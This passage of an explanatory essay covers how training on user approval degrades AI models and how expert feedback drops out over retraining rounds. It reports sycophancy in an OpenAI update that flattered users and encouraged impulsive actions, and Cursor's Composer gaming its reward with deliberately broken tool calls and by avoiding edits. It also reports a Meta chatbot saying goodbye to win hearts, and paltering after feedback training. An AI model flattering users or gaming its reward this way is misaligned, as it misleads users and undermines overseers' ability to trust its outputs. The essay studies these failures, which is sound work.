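Before release, the update generally did well in automated evaluations, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage. Some of its expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though others were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the favourable numbers, and decided to launch.

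The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early use and feedback that something was wrong. That night it changed the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, and the restoration took about 24 hours.

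OpenAI said that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It said that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift. It also found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. Since OpenAI has not published a version of the update without the thumbs reward, outsiders can't tell how much of the problem that reward caused.

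The episode supports the claim that a company can train on users' approval, see approval rise in a test and still release a worse model. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of losing experts' feedback. OpenAI had expert judgement before the launch and overruled it. Those experts were experienced in designing model behaviour rather than specialists in the subjects of the model's answers, and OpenAI does not say that such specialists had stopped giving feedback.

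The quick reversal is also a poor guide to how long other errors would last. Anyone can notice a chatbot praising a terrible idea, and many people did. If an update had made the chatbot slightly more likely to recommend daily methotrexate, most users would have had no reason to complain.

OpenAI has said it will treat problems with hallucination, deception or personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy before release and to give more weight to testers' judgements. These changes address the mistake of overruling experts, but only for problems the testers know enough to notice.

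### Products that train on users' behaviour

Companies have continued to train on what users do. Cursor's autocomplete feature, Tab, handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of its reward: 0.75 for a suggestion that the programmer accepts, −0.25 for one the programmer rejects and zero for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

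0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Training therefore favours showing a suggestion when its chance of acceptance is above 25%. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and the share that programmers accepted rose by 28% relative to the old rate. If the number of opportunities to make suggestions stayed the same, programmers accepted only about 1% more suggestions in total, so most of the benefit was fewer interruptions.

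This reward can favour flawed code even when most users are experts. Suppose experts accept a faulty suggestion 10% of the time and other programmers accept it 60% of the time. If both groups see the same suggestion, the overall acceptance rate stays above 25% until experts make up 70% of users. The actual reward is more complicated, and the model may adapt to the code each person is writing, but if a product's threshold is only 25% acceptance, many more critical users are needed to suppress an attractive error.

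Training on later edits, as Cursor does with its coding agent, Composer, gives programmers more time to find faults, but it also created loopholes. Jackson and colleagues originally discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid request to a tool, such as one for reading a file. Composer learned to make broken requests on tasks it was likely to fail, because doing so avoided a bad score. Cursor fixed this by counting the broken requests as failures. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the share of responses with edits was falling and changed the reward.

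The first loophole shows that missing data can distort training as well as measurement. Discarding the broken requests removed failures from the data, so training rewarded whatever removed more of them. An expert who silently closes a chat after a bad answer can have a similar effect if the company trains only on conversations that received feedback. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are hard to fool because they are trying to get work done, and that each attempt to cheat the reward becomes a bug report. That is a good argument for code that crashes, but it assumes someone notices the failure.

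Meta's experiment with hearts produced more direct evidence about accuracy. Its reward model predicted changes in the rate of hearts with a correlation of 0.95 across ten versions of the chatbot. But Han and colleagues found it poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, even though users sometimes gave hearts to answers they believed were correct. The researchers concluded that the model was probably useful only for improving tone and style.

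Training on hearts had other drawbacks. The average helpfulness score fell by about 4% in the version with a moderate weight on user approval and 16% in the one with a heavier weight. The rate of unsafe responses to prompts designed to provoke them rose from 11.4% to about 12.8% in both. People often give a heart as they end a conversation, so the chatbot started saying goodbye more often. The share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% in the moderate version and 2.8% in the heavier one, which sometimes repeated it over and over. The researchers also saw the reward model penalise appropriate refusals, because users rarely give those a heart.

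*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a related experiment on misleading language. After a model was trained on human feedback, more than 80% of its responses received the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase. In a marketplace test, the model also used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with technically true statements). Neither this experiment nor Meta's compared groups with different numbers of experts, so both show only the general risks of training for approval.

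### When other rewards can correct the votes

The main objection to all this is that companies rarely train on user feedback alone. Suppose a model's reward is 70% correctness and 30% user approval. A checker gives the correct methotrexate answer a lead of one point, while users put it 0.31 points behind. The combined lead is

0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 0.31 ≈ +0.61

The correct answer wins easily, even with few expert votes. But if the checker can't distinguish the two doses, it contributes nothing, and the correct answer's combined lead is −0.09. User approval then decides the result despite its low weight.

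Several rewards can also fail to correct one another if they apply to different prompts. Han and colleagues used separate sets of prompts for helpfulness, safety and hearts, so a response that scored well for hearts was not necessarily scored for helpfulness. They suggest that a future system could reward hearts only when a response is also helpful enough. Lambert argues that training a model on several rewards will improve whichever is easiest to satisfy, and he thinks this happened with GPT-4o. In its account, OpenAI says only that the changes together weakened the model's main reward.

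For some tasks, companies can replace human judgement with an automatic check. They can run a program against tests, or use software to verify each step of a mathematical proof. When Wen and colleagues rewarded their models for correctness instead of approval, the models became more accurate, and people's acceptance of wrong answers rose much less. A company that grades code with tests can lose many expert users without training its model to write broken programs, as long as the tests cover what matters.

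Incomplete automatic tests can have the same weakness as inexperienced raters. Wen and colleagues' original programming reward used only the two easiest tests, and the model learned to pass those without solving the whole problem. Software could compare a methotrexate dose with a reference book and catch a daily schedule, but it would be harder to check automatically whether the chatbot should have asked about the patient's kidneys before recommending any dose. A patient who liked the answer might not know that the question was missing.

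## How the expert share can shrink with each retraining

Each retrained model affects who stays to rate the next one. If it serves experts worse than the last version did, more of them may leave, and the next round of training will include even fewer expert judgements. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) sets out a mathematical model of this loop that several later papers build on. In one of its examples, speech recognition makes more errors for people with minority accents, so they may stop using it and supply less speech for training the next version.

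### The retention model

Users belong to groups, and training happens in rounds. The expected size of group k in the next round is

λₖ(t+1) = λₖ(t) × ν(Rₖ) + bₖ

Here λₖ(t) is the group's expected size in round t, and bₖ is the number of new users who join it each round. Rₖ, the group's average loss, measures how badly the current model serves it. The function ν maps that loss to a retention rate, the fraction of the group that stays, and this rate falls as the loss rises. Each round, the developer retrains the model to minimise the average loss across current users, so a larger group has more influence.

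Suppose experts want the model to output 0 and everyone else wants 1. A group's loss is the squared distance between the output and what the group wants, and its retention rate is one minus its loss. The output that minimises the average loss is the average of what users want. The product starts with 20 experts and 80 others, and 10 experts and 40 others join each round.

| Round | Experts | Others | Expert share | Output | Experts who stay | Others who stay |
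|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20 | 80 | 20.0% | 0.80 | 36.0% | 96.0% |
| 1 | 17.2 | 116.8 | 12.8% | 0.87 | 24.0% | 98.4% |
| 2 | 14.1 | 154.9 | 8.4% | 0.92 | 16.0% | 99.3% |
| 3 | 12.3 | 193.8 | 6.0% | 0.94 | 11.5% | 99.6% |

A fifth of new users are experts in every round, yet after three rounds experts make up only 6% of all users. Ten new experts arrive each round, but almost all of them leave after a single round, so their number levels off just above ten. Users who aren't experts rarely leave, and the company's total number of users has doubled over the three rounds.

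### When a balanced mix lasts

Now suppose the two groups are the same size and gain equal numbers of new users. The model outputs 0.5, both groups have a loss of 0.25, and 75% of each group stays. If a few extra people happen to join one group, retraining moves the output towards them. More of that group then stays and more of the other leaves. For two equal groups, the condition that Hashimoto and colleagues derive amounts to multiplying a small gap between the groups each round by

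g = ν + (s × c) ÷ 2

In this formula, ν is the retention rate at the balance point, s is how much retention falls per unit of loss, and c measures how strongly the groups pull the model in different directions. In the example, ν is 0.75 and both s and c are 1, so g is 1.25. The gap grows by a quarter each round, and one group eventually dominates.

The balance can last if people's decisions to leave depend less on quality. Suppose the retention rate is 0.85 minus 0.4 times the loss. At the balance point, 75% of each group still stays, but g is now 0.95, so gaps gradually close. A product whose users leave mainly because they change jobs or finish a degree is therefore less likely to end up serving only one group than a product whose users leave over bad answers.

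A stable mix may still contain few experts. With this weaker response to quality, and with 10 experts and 40 others joining each round as before, the expert share falls from 20% to about 7% and stays there.

The balance is most fragile when the best output can't be a compromise between the groups. Hashimoto and colleagues show this by replacing the squared distance with the plain distance. The best output then jumps to whatever the larger group wants, and no retention function can keep two equal groups in balance. A chatbot recommending a schedule for methotrexate is closer to this case, since no sensible answer lies halfway between weekly and daily.

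### Simulations and an autocomplete test

A group can disappear even when it starts out the same size as the others. In a simulation, Hashimoto and colleagues started two groups with 1,000 users each and added 1,000 to each group every round. A simple classifier could serve both groups well, but the classifier that best suited one group was right only half the time for the other. Users left each group in proportion to the current classifier's error rate for that group. Accuracy was high and similar for both groups at first, until chance differences in their sizes began to skew the training toward one of them. In most runs, accuracy for one group fell rapidly after about 300 rounds, and in the run the paper illustrates, almost nobody from that group was left after 500.

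How soon this would matter depends on how often a company retrains. Completing 300 rounds would take about two months at one version every five hours, the fastest pace Cursor has reported for its coding agent, and 25 years at one version a month. People also need time to notice that a product has got worse, so very fast retraining wouldn't necessarily speed up their leaving by as much.

The researchers also tested autocomplete systems with people. They trained the systems on 366,361 tweets, varying the share in African-American English from 10% to 90%, with the rest in Standard American English. Each of 1,000 online workers used one system to retype ten tweets in one of the two dialects, rated their satisfaction, and said whether they would keep using it. The researchers used these answers to estimate how each group's retention depended on the training mix, then simulated many rounds of retraining.

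The study therefore collected real opinions but didn't observe anyone leaving a product. Each worker tried one system once, and answering "no" on a survey is easier than giving up a product. The researchers also assigned the dialects, so the workers may not have typed as they normally do.

### Training for the worst-served group

Hashimoto and colleagues propose that developers minimise the loss of the worst-served group instead of the average. Their method, distributionally robust optimisation, doesn't require the developer to know who belongs to which group, only a lower limit on how small a group it should protect. In practice, training minimises the average of

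max(loss − η, 0)²

where η is a threshold. Examples with a loss below η count for nothing, and those far above it count heavily.

In the worked case, minimising the worst group's loss gives an output of 0.5. Then 75% of each group stays each round, so the expert share remains at 20%. After three rounds the company has about 32 experts instead of 12, but only 158 total users instead of 206. In the first round alone, non-experts' loss rises from 0.04 to 0.25. A company might accept that in exchange for better feedback, but its non-expert users would have reason to object.

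The drawback was smaller in the researchers' own tests. In their simulation, the method kept the minority's accuracy at about 80%, and still reached 75% for a group making up 1% of users. For autocomplete, it raised median satisfaction among people typing African-American English from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and their estimated retention from 70% to 85%. Satisfaction and retention fell slightly among people typing Standard American English.

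The method finds neglected users by their high losses, so it works only if the data records those losses. A pharmacist who leaves without giving feedback adds none, and a patient's thumbs-up for a dangerous dose would count as a low loss. Hashimoto and colleagues also warn that malicious users can create high-loss examples that look like a neglected minority. Careless clicks could create them too, so a company that gave more weight to every unusual complaint would amplify some mistaken ones.

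### What has to be equal

A fairness rule can fail to protect a small group if it equalises something other than what makes people leave. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (Zhang, Tekin and colleagues, 2019) compared four fairness rules for software that makes yes-or-no decisions about two groups. The rules gave both groups the same cut-off score, rate of positive decisions, rate of false positives, or average loss.

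When people left because of errors, only equalising the loss kept each group's share of users in line with its share of new users. Under the other rules, one group came to dominate, sometimes even when more new users were joining the other. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, once a group's share starts to fall, it will keep falling. The right rule depends on the product, since people may leave a speech recogniser because of its errors but a lender because of its rejections.

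Equal accuracy may not be enough to keep experts. In the earlier example of 10,000 answers, the chatbot was equally accurate for both groups, but experts noticed errors in 24% of the answers they received and other users in 6%. If noticed errors drive people away, experts will leave faster. To lower the experts' figure to 6%, the company would have to cut the error rate in their answers from 30% to 7.5%.

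The models so far treat everyone who joins as new. Chen, Li and Zhang (2023), in *Asymptotically Fair Participation in Machine Learning Models*, also let people return. In their simulation, people stay after a correct result and usually leave after a wrong one, and those who have left have a small chance of coming back each round. They argue that correcting a model one round at a time is short-sighted. Their method plans over many rounds, and it kept the minority engaged by favouring it slightly. However, the chance of returning doesn't depend on whether the model has improved, which is probably what a pharmacist would most want to know before trying the model again.

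### Unusual users who do the work themselves

People may also give up on AI because explaining what they want takes too long. *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls* (Castro, Gao and Martin, 2023) models users who differ in taste, such as journalists with different political leanings who use a chatbot to draft articles. Each user can accept the default output, spend effort steering it towards her own taste, or do the task herself, which takes a fixed amount of effort. Users with common tastes accept the default, those with less common tastes steer the output, and those with the most unusual tastes do the task themselves.

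The researchers then retrained the AI on whatever people produced. When everyone had to use it, the outputs generally became more alike with repeated retraining, which made unusual tastes even harder to satisfy. When people could work alone, those with the most unusual tastes did so, and their work added variety to the next training set. The AI then suited more people, who went back to using it, and the cycle began again. Castro and colleagues prove that as long as the burden of working alone is finite, variety can't disappear for good.

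Nothing similar makes up for experts' missing feedback. A pharmacist who publishes her own leaflet may well supply text for training a later chatbot, but her judgement that the AI draft was wrong goes unrecorded. If the leaflet stays inside a hospital, the company gets neither the text nor the judgement. In addition, every AI output in the model is assumed to be good enough to use, so the model describes people who leave over style better than people who leave over a dangerous dose.

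### When everyone needs the same answer

In the worked case, experts wanted 0 and others wanted 1, so any improvement for one group made things worse for the other. With methotrexate, pharmacists and patients both need the weekly dose, so a model that always gave it would serve everyone. But the two groups differ in whether they can tell when the model gets the dose wrong.

The retention formula can represent this difference. Suppose that 5% of each group leave every round for reasons unrelated to errors, and that people also leave in proportion to the errors they notice. Experts notice 80% of errors and others notice 20%. As before, 10 experts and 40 others join each round. If the error rate stays constant, each group's size settles at the number who join each round divided by the fraction who leave.

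| Error rate | Experts leaving each round | Others leaving each round | Experts in the long run | Expert share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 7.4% | 5.6% | 135 | 15.9% |
| 30% | 29% | 11% | 34 | 8.7% |
| 50% | 45% | 15% | 22 | 7.7% |

Experts are under-represented at every error rate, but raising the rate from 30% to 50% lowers their share by only one percentage point, because most of the experts who would leave have already left. Cutting the error rate to 3% nearly doubles their share. If the company can improve accuracy without relying on users' votes, for instance with automatic checks or paid physicians, it can bring experts back, and their votes can then help improve the next model.

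Votes alone might not be enough, since all three shares are below the 20% needed for the correct dose to win in the earlier voting example. The table's figures also depend on pharmacists continuing to join at the same rate. If the chatbot gets a bad reputation in the profession, fewer will try it, and an improvement could take much longer to reach them.

### Moving to another product

An expert who leaves one product may start improving another. *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining* (Dean, Curmei and colleagues, 2022) extends the retention model to several competing services. In its model, people shift their time towards whichever service works better for them, and each service retrains on its own users. Except in special cases, an outcome is stable only if each group uses a single service. In the worked case, one service could output 0 for the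 experts and another could output 1 for everyone else, and neither group would have any loss.

Competition doesn't help every group. In a simulation with 50 groups, Dean and colleagues started with two services and repeatedly split one in two. Total loss fell as the number of services grew, but some groups ended up worse off.

People in this model can tell which service is better for them, which is the bigger problem for the argument about experts. If pharmacists moved to a specialised medical chatbot, a patient who wrongly believes she should take methotrexate daily would have no reason to follow them. She would stay with a general chatbot that no longer gets their corrections.

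Usage data suggests that people choose different models for different work. OpenRouter, which gives developers access to many companies' models, reported in *State of AI* (2026) that programming and technology made up more than 80% of the use of Anthropic's Claude on its platform in 2025. Role-play and casual conversation often made up over two-thirds of the use of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. But OpenRouter's users are disproportionately developers, and the kind of task someone gives a model doesn't show how much they know about the subject.

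The same data shows that a model's mix of users can change without anyone leaving. For most of the period, programming often accounted for more than 80% of the use of xAI's models. The range of tasks broadened sharply in late November 2025, when the company made a model free in some consumer apps. This probably attracted many people who weren't developers. In the retention model, their arrival would be a jump in new non-experts, which would lower the expert share even if every expert stayed.

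Some people also came back. Among users who started with DeepSeek's R1 model in April 2025, the share active each month fell at first, then rose around the third month. *State of AI* attributes this to people trying alternatives and finding that DeepSeek suited their work better. That may be right, but OpenRouter counted anyone who used the model in a given month as retained, so irregular users could account for some of the rise. The data doesn't show whether those who returned were experts.

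### Evidence from language models

No one appears to have published a measurement of this loop in a deployed language model. The nearest evidence from a real product covers only the link between dissatisfaction and leaving. Han and colleagues at Meta found that new users whose first-day thumbs-down rate was ten percentage points higher had 7% lower odds of still being active in their second week. They didn't separate experts from other users, and a correlation can't show that the bad answers caused people to leave.

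The effect of repeated retraining is easier to study in simulation. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) retrained small AI agents every night on the day's apparent successes. The simulated users always came back, so the experiments don't cover users leaving, but they do test what happens when a model keeps learning from people who can't see its mistakes.

In one experiment, the agents handled customer requests for an airline and a shop. Customers couldn't see the company's database, so they didn't know whether an agent had really cancelled a flight. A separate model read their closing messages and chose the conversations that seemed to have gone well. It usually interpreted the messages correctly, but in 80% of the conversations it chose, the customer had thanked the agent for a task it had failed to complete. Over 30 days, the larger agent's success rate on test tasks fell from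 23% to 4%.

Mistaken thanks were one cause of the decline, but training the same agent only on conversations that had truly succeeded also lowered its success rate, from 23% to 13%. This was mainly because it got worse at phone-support tasks that it never practised. With three runs of each kind, the difference between that 13% and the 4% after training on customers' reactions could be due to chance. The difference was much clearer on airline tasks, where the agent succeeded 35% of the time after training on true successes and 2% of the time after training on customers' reactions.

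In a simulated online shop, users knew whether they had got what they wanted, but some gave up politely. One wrote "thank you so much for trying to help me!" and left without buying anything, and the software that scored users' reactions recorded a complete success. Three of five agents learned from messages like this on the first night, almost stopped completing purchases, and never recovered.

Kongsilp then built a stricter reader that ignored any reaction without a clear verdict on the result. For two weeks, four of the five agents trained this way scored close to agents trained on true outcomes. But the reader accepted only about two examples a day, and by day 60 those four agents scored between 9 and 22 out of 100, while the agents trained on true outcomes scored about 62. Very few of the four agents' training examples were failures, and the cause of the decline is still unknown. Limiting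 an agent trained on true outcomes to two examples a day would test whether the shortage of feedback caused the decline.

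## Ways to bring expert judgement back into the data

Reweighting can make existing expert ratings count for more, but it can't supply missing ones. A company that lacks expert ratings needs corrective sampling, which means deliberately collecting judgements from people who don't volunteer feedback. It can hire other experts or build checks that do part of an expert's work, but it has to ask the experts who opted out to learn what they thought.

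### Following up people who said nothing

In 1946, the statisticians Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz published a method for dealing with people who don't answer surveys. Postal surveys were cheap, but many people ignored them. Interviewers got more answers but cost much more. In Hansen and Hurwitz's method, called two-phase sampling, researchers post the questionnaire to everyone in the sample, then send interviewers to a random selection of those who didn't reply.

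Suppose that experts have 2,000 interactions with a chatbot and rate 20 of them, approving of 90%. The company picks 100 of the other 1,980 at random and pays the experts involved to judge the answers they received. They approve of 60%. Because the company chose those 100 at random, they can stand for all 1,980, while the 20 volunteers count only for themselves:

(20 × 90% + 1,980 × 60%) ÷ 2,000 = 60.3%

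The volunteers' ratings were almost 30 points too favourable, and reweighting those 20 ratings could not have revealed the error. The new estimate has a margin of error of about 9.5 points, nearly all of it from the small follow-up. The estimate is precise enough to rule out 90%, but the company would need about 400 follow-ups to halve the margin.

Hansen and Hurwitz assumed that everyone in the follow-up would answer. Neusy, Beaumont and colleagues (2022), in *Non-response follow-up for business surveys*, call this assumption strong and no longer realistic. If only 60 of the 100 experts reply and 36 of them approve, the approval rate among those who reply is still 60%, but 40 judgements are missing. Overall approval could be from 37% to 76%, depending on what those 40 experts thought. The company could treat the 60 as representative of all 100, but that would again assume that experts who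 don't reply resemble those who do.

It therefore matters how hard the company tries to reach each person. Neusy and colleagues simulated follow-ups with a fixed budget, using data from real business surveys. The best approach was roughly to choose a sample just large enough to use up the budget if staff kept calling each business until it answered or refused. A company with money for 400 phone calls should therefore choose fewer than 400 experts and call back those who don't answer. Neusy and colleagues expect most of their conclusions to hold for surveys of people too.

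Some researchers have argued that putting extra effort into reaching under-represented groups removes no more bias than good weighting would. Sending pharmacists more requests may therefore achieve little if the same few willing pharmacists answer them.

A survey of American nurses shows that following up with nonrespondents can work with busy professionals. *Double Sample to Minimize Bias Due to Non-response in a Mail Survey* (Smith, 2009) describes a questionnaire mailed to about 165,000 nurses in California and Pennsylvania, partly to learn how their hospitals were run. Only 27% replied in California and 39% in Pennsylvania. The researchers then randomly selected 1,300 nonrespondents and offered them money and a shorter questionnaire, and 91% answered.

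The nurses who had not replied at first differed in some ways from those who had. In California, 10.6% of them were men, compared with 6.0% of the first respondents, and 15.8% were of Filipino origin, compared with 10.0%. But in each state the two groups gave their hospitals the same average rating, 2.18 on a four-point scale in California and 2.33 in Pennsylvania. In Pennsylvania, the nurses who had not replied at first reported slightly more burnout (3.37 compared with 3.24 on a seven-point scale).

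So professionals who don't give feedback don't always have a worse opinion than those who do. A chatbot company could pay for a follow-up and find that the pharmacists who hadn't responded think much the same as the others. Its estimate would also become less precise, because the combined estimate relies heavily on the small second sample. For the hospital ratings, Smith calculates that the combined estimate's typical error was more than four times that of the original survey. But the researchers couldn't have known that the original survey was sound without doing the follow-up. The nurses were also still working in the hospitals they rated, whereas a pharmacist may have stopped using a chatbot because of what she saw.

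A chatbot company also has to know which users are experts, and many business contracts restrict what it may do with their conversations. It could show each expert an answer she received earlier, inside her own account, so that no one else needs to read the conversation. An expert paid to reread an answer will probably examine it more carefully than she did the first time. Her judgement is then a better guide to whether the answer was right than to how she felt when she got it, which helps if the company wants to use her judgement for training.

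### Exit interviews and randomly timed requests

The company needs exit interviews with a random sample of people who have stopped using the product, or who still use it but no longer ask about their own field, because a follow-up of recent conversations can't reach a pharmacist who left in the spring. An expert reviewer can check whether the last answers she received contained errors, and an interview can establish whether she noticed them and left because of them.

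Interviewers should first ask experts who stopped using a model what they use now and why they switched, because "Did you notice any mistakes?" invites a yes. They should wait until later to show the experts some of the answers the model gave them and ask what is wrong with them. Even then, people may misremember. Someone who left because of the price might sincerely recall leaving over a bad answer.

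Interviews are better for discovering why people stopped using a model than for measuring how common each reason is. If one in ten of them stopped because of dosing errors, interviewing 30 chosen at random would give a 96% chance of including at least one who left for that reason. But the company would need several hundred interviews to estimate the share reliably.

The company can ask people who still use the product for ratings at random moments. Users choose when to press a feedback button, and that choice may depend on what they think of the answer. Random timing makes the chance of being asked independent of their opinion. Users can still ignore the request, but the company knows whom it asked and can compare response rates between subjects and professions.

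If the company requested feedback after randomly chosen answers, most requests would go to heavy users. At a rate of one answer in 200, a programmer who gets 100 answers a day would get a request every two days, while a pharmacist who asks two questions a week would get one about every two years. The company should instead choose people at random, then choose one answer from each. If it wants an average across all answers, it can weight the results by the number of answers each person gets. It should also email some requests later, because a user who sees a dangerous dose and closes the tab won't see a question below the answer.

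### Cheaper corrections, with a reply

The company can also make it easier for experts to give feedback unprompted. The interface used for *JuICE* would suit this well, as it had native speakers highlight the faulty words, write a short explanation and rate how serious the error was. A pharmacist could highlight "daily", type "weekly" and mark the error as dangerous in a few seconds. If the company stored only the sentence containing the error instead of the whole conversation, she could report it without sending a patient's notes.

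Experts might also make more corrections if they got something in return. After a visitor votes, the French government's voting site shows which models wrote the answers and estimates how much energy they used. As Termignon and colleagues note, the site offers no payment, rankings or badges, yet people have voted in large numbers. A small, immediate reward can evidently attract the general public, though specialists with less time may want more.

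A better reward for an expert might be evidence that someone acted on her correction. The company could tell the pharmacist that its staff had confirmed the error, and write again when a new version gave the right schedule. Gans and colleagues' account of airline complaints, in which customers speak up because they expect a response, suggests that this would help. But chatbot users may behave differently from airline customers, so the company should test the idea by replying to a random half of the experts who write in and comparing how many in each half write again.

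Making corrections easier to submit would also attract mistaken and malicious ones. To catch mistakes, *JuICE* had other native speakers review each marked error and kept it only if every human reviewer agreed. That rule removes careless reports, but it would also discard an error that only one specialist could recognise. For a dosing correction, the company should check a reference book or ask a second pharmacist instead of letting other users vote.

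### What expert judgements cost

Companies can avoid the problem of silent users by paying experts to review answers, as OpenAI does with physicians, but the cost limits how many answers they can check. If a pharmacist charges $100 an hour and checks 12 answers in that time, checking all 10,000 answers in the earlier example would cost about $83,000, or twice that with a second opinion on each. A popular chatbot may produce 10,000 answers in minutes.

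Experts' first judgements can also be inconsistent. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to score research proposals written by a model. For each research question, four researchers scored the proposals on their own, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

Before the discussion, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched those of the other pair of researchers 53% of the time. Afterward, the figure was 68%, counting only preferences that researchers held with strong confidence. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, but others arose because someone had misread the proposal. A short conversation can fix a misreading, so it may be a better use of money than a third or fourth independent opinion.

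For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points out of five. Estimated agreement on the remaining 92 pairs was 77%. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%. Part of the improvement comes from dropping close calls, so a company that filtered its labels the same way would get cleaner data, but about easier questions.

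Hired experts also aren't the same people as the ones who left. A panel of hospital pharmacists may know little about the questions people ask at a village pharmacy, and the panel sees only the answers the company selects. Pay also affects who joins, as it may have when METR cut developers' pay.

Mercor, one of the companies that specialise in expert judgements, has specialists grade models on tasks that resemble professional work. It contrasts this with voting sites, which record only the answer that people prefer. Mercor has a commercial interest in that comparison, but the distinction is real, because an expert following a marking scheme has to look for errors such as a wrong dose, while a voter can choose the warmer answer without giving a reason.

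### Voting sites for specialists

A voting site can get experts' judgements more cheaply if it gives them something useful in return. *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a site where researchers ask questions about scientific research. The site finds relevant passages from published papers, two randomly chosen models each write an answer from those passages, and the researcher votes. The site removes bolding and bullet points so that formatting has less influence on the vote.

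The first phase involved 102 researchers from the natural sciences, healthcare, engineering, and the humanities and social sciences. The site has since collected 20,832 votes on 47 models. Voters called 8.4% of the comparisons a tie and said both answers were bad in 2.8%.

Each *SciArena* voter gets two summaries of the literature in return, so the free-rider problem is much weaker than it is for someone correcting a chatbot. Zhao and colleagues asked four researchers to spend an hour with *SciArena* and an hour with each of several commercial tools. All four wanted to keep using *SciArena*, and they found its citations more relevant than those from ChatGPT's search feature and Perplexity, an AI search engine. Four people are too few to show that researchers in general would return, but the approach is sensible because it gives experts a reason to visit other than wanting to help.

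It is less certain that they know the answers to their own questions. A third of the questions are requests to explain a concept, and another quarter are about the state of the art. One is about the current challenges in characterising large RNA molecules. A specialist might ask that to test the models, but a chemist who is new to RNA would ask it to learn, and she would then vote as an intelligent outsider.

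Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, identifies experts from the prompts they type. In November 2025 it launched a ranking that, according to Arena's *Studying the Frontier*, includes only the hardest prompts from expert users. LMArena's *Arena Expert and Occupational Categories* describes further rankings by field, such as medicine and healthcare or legal and government. The method requires little extra work because it sorts votes the site would have collected anyway. But it can misclassify users, since a patient may paste in a difficult question from a medical forum and a pharmacist may ask a short, simple one.

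Arena reports that the expert ranking separates leading models well. That would be useful for comparing similar models, but it doesn't show that the voters were right. If they all believed the same confidently stated error, their votes could clearly separate two models but rank them in the wrong order.

Scale Labs instead uses information about the person. In a study of 108,176 prompts from its own voting site, it took each user's latest job title from their résumé and had a language model sort it into one of 12 groups of professions. A job title is better evidence of medical training than a well-phrased question. But with only 12 groups, a pharmacist may well be placed with dentists and surgeons, who could miss an error in a methotrexate dose.

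Voting sites also need a way to reject both answers. If both recommend taking methotrexate daily, which is dangerous, a pharmacist who must choose will pick the better written one. Arena lets voters mark both as bad, and AI Engineer describes an analysis that measures dissatisfaction as the share of these votes in contests between the 25 highest-ranked models. The usual formula for training a reward model can't use such a vote because it depends only on the gap between the two answers' scores, which can be the same whether both answers are excellent or both could kill someone. A company that wants to learn from these votes has to train on them separately.

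### Sending questions to people who can judge them

Experts can review only a small share of answers, so it matters which ones they see. Suppose a company has 1,000 answers and can pay pharmacists to review 100 of them. Of the 1,000, 100 are about doses, and 20 of those contain a serious error. Pharmacists notice 80% of such errors. If the company picks answers at random, the pharmacists will see about ten on doses and catch one or two of the errors. If it sends them all 100 answers about doses, they will catch 16.

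The company needs to know which raters are good at which subjects. It can find out by planting errors in some answers, as long as it also records how often each rater objects to sound ones. It can then send new answers on each subject to raters with good records on it. It should also send a few answers at random, because an expert who sees only answers about dosing won't notice if the chatbot starts giving bad advice about vaccines. If the company records the chance each answer had of being chosen for review, it can weight the reviews to estimate quality across all answers.

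If a company sends answers to an expert only when ordinary raters disagree, it will miss any error that all of those raters miss, just as it would with a majority vote. It could send every answer that at least one rater objects to. If each of five raters independently has a 10% chance of noticing an error, 41% of these errors would reach an expert. But if each rater also objects to 5% of sound answers, so would 23% of the sound answers. For subjects where errors can kill, it is safer to send answers to experts regardless of what other raters think.

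Asking for volunteers would skew the feedback again. OpenAI's plan for an opt-in "alpha" test, for instance, would gather opinions from people interested in giving direct feedback before a launch. If 400 of 1,000 pharmacists like a chatbot, and 10% of them volunteer but only 2% of the other 600 do, the test group will have 40 satisfied pharmacists and 12 dissatisfied ones. That means 77% of the group will like the chatbot, compared with 40% of all the pharmacists. Volunteers can still find faults that nobody else has reported. But to learn how common those faults are, or how most experts feel, the company has to choose people at random, include some who have left, pay them and count those who refuse.

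### Rubrics and automatic checks

An expert who writes a rubric, a list of criteria with points attached, can help judge thousands of answers instead of one. For the question about methotrexate, a pharmacist might award ten points for saying that the drug is taken once a week, five for asking about kidney problems and three for mentioning folic acid, which doctors often prescribe with it. She might deduct ten for recommending a daily dose.

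Under this rubric, a terse answer that gives only the correct schedule scores 10 out of 18. A warm, thorough answer that covers kidneys and folic acid but recommends a daily dose scores −2. Once the rubric exists, any literate person or language model can apply it.

OpenAI has done this on a large scale for medicine. For *HealthBench* (Arora, Wei and colleagues, 2025), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations about health, roughly ten for each. A language model then checks whether a chatbot's reply meets each criterion. Developers can therefore test every new version against physicians' standards at little expense, even if no physician uses the product.

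Rubrics cover only what their writers thought of. A rubric that checks a drug's weekly schedule but not advice about missed doses would deduct nothing from an answer that gives the right schedule but tells the patient to double the next dose if she misses one. Training against a fixed rubric would reward a model for meeting the listed criteria, whatever else it got wrong. Experts therefore need to keep reading new answers and adding criteria for the mistakes they find.

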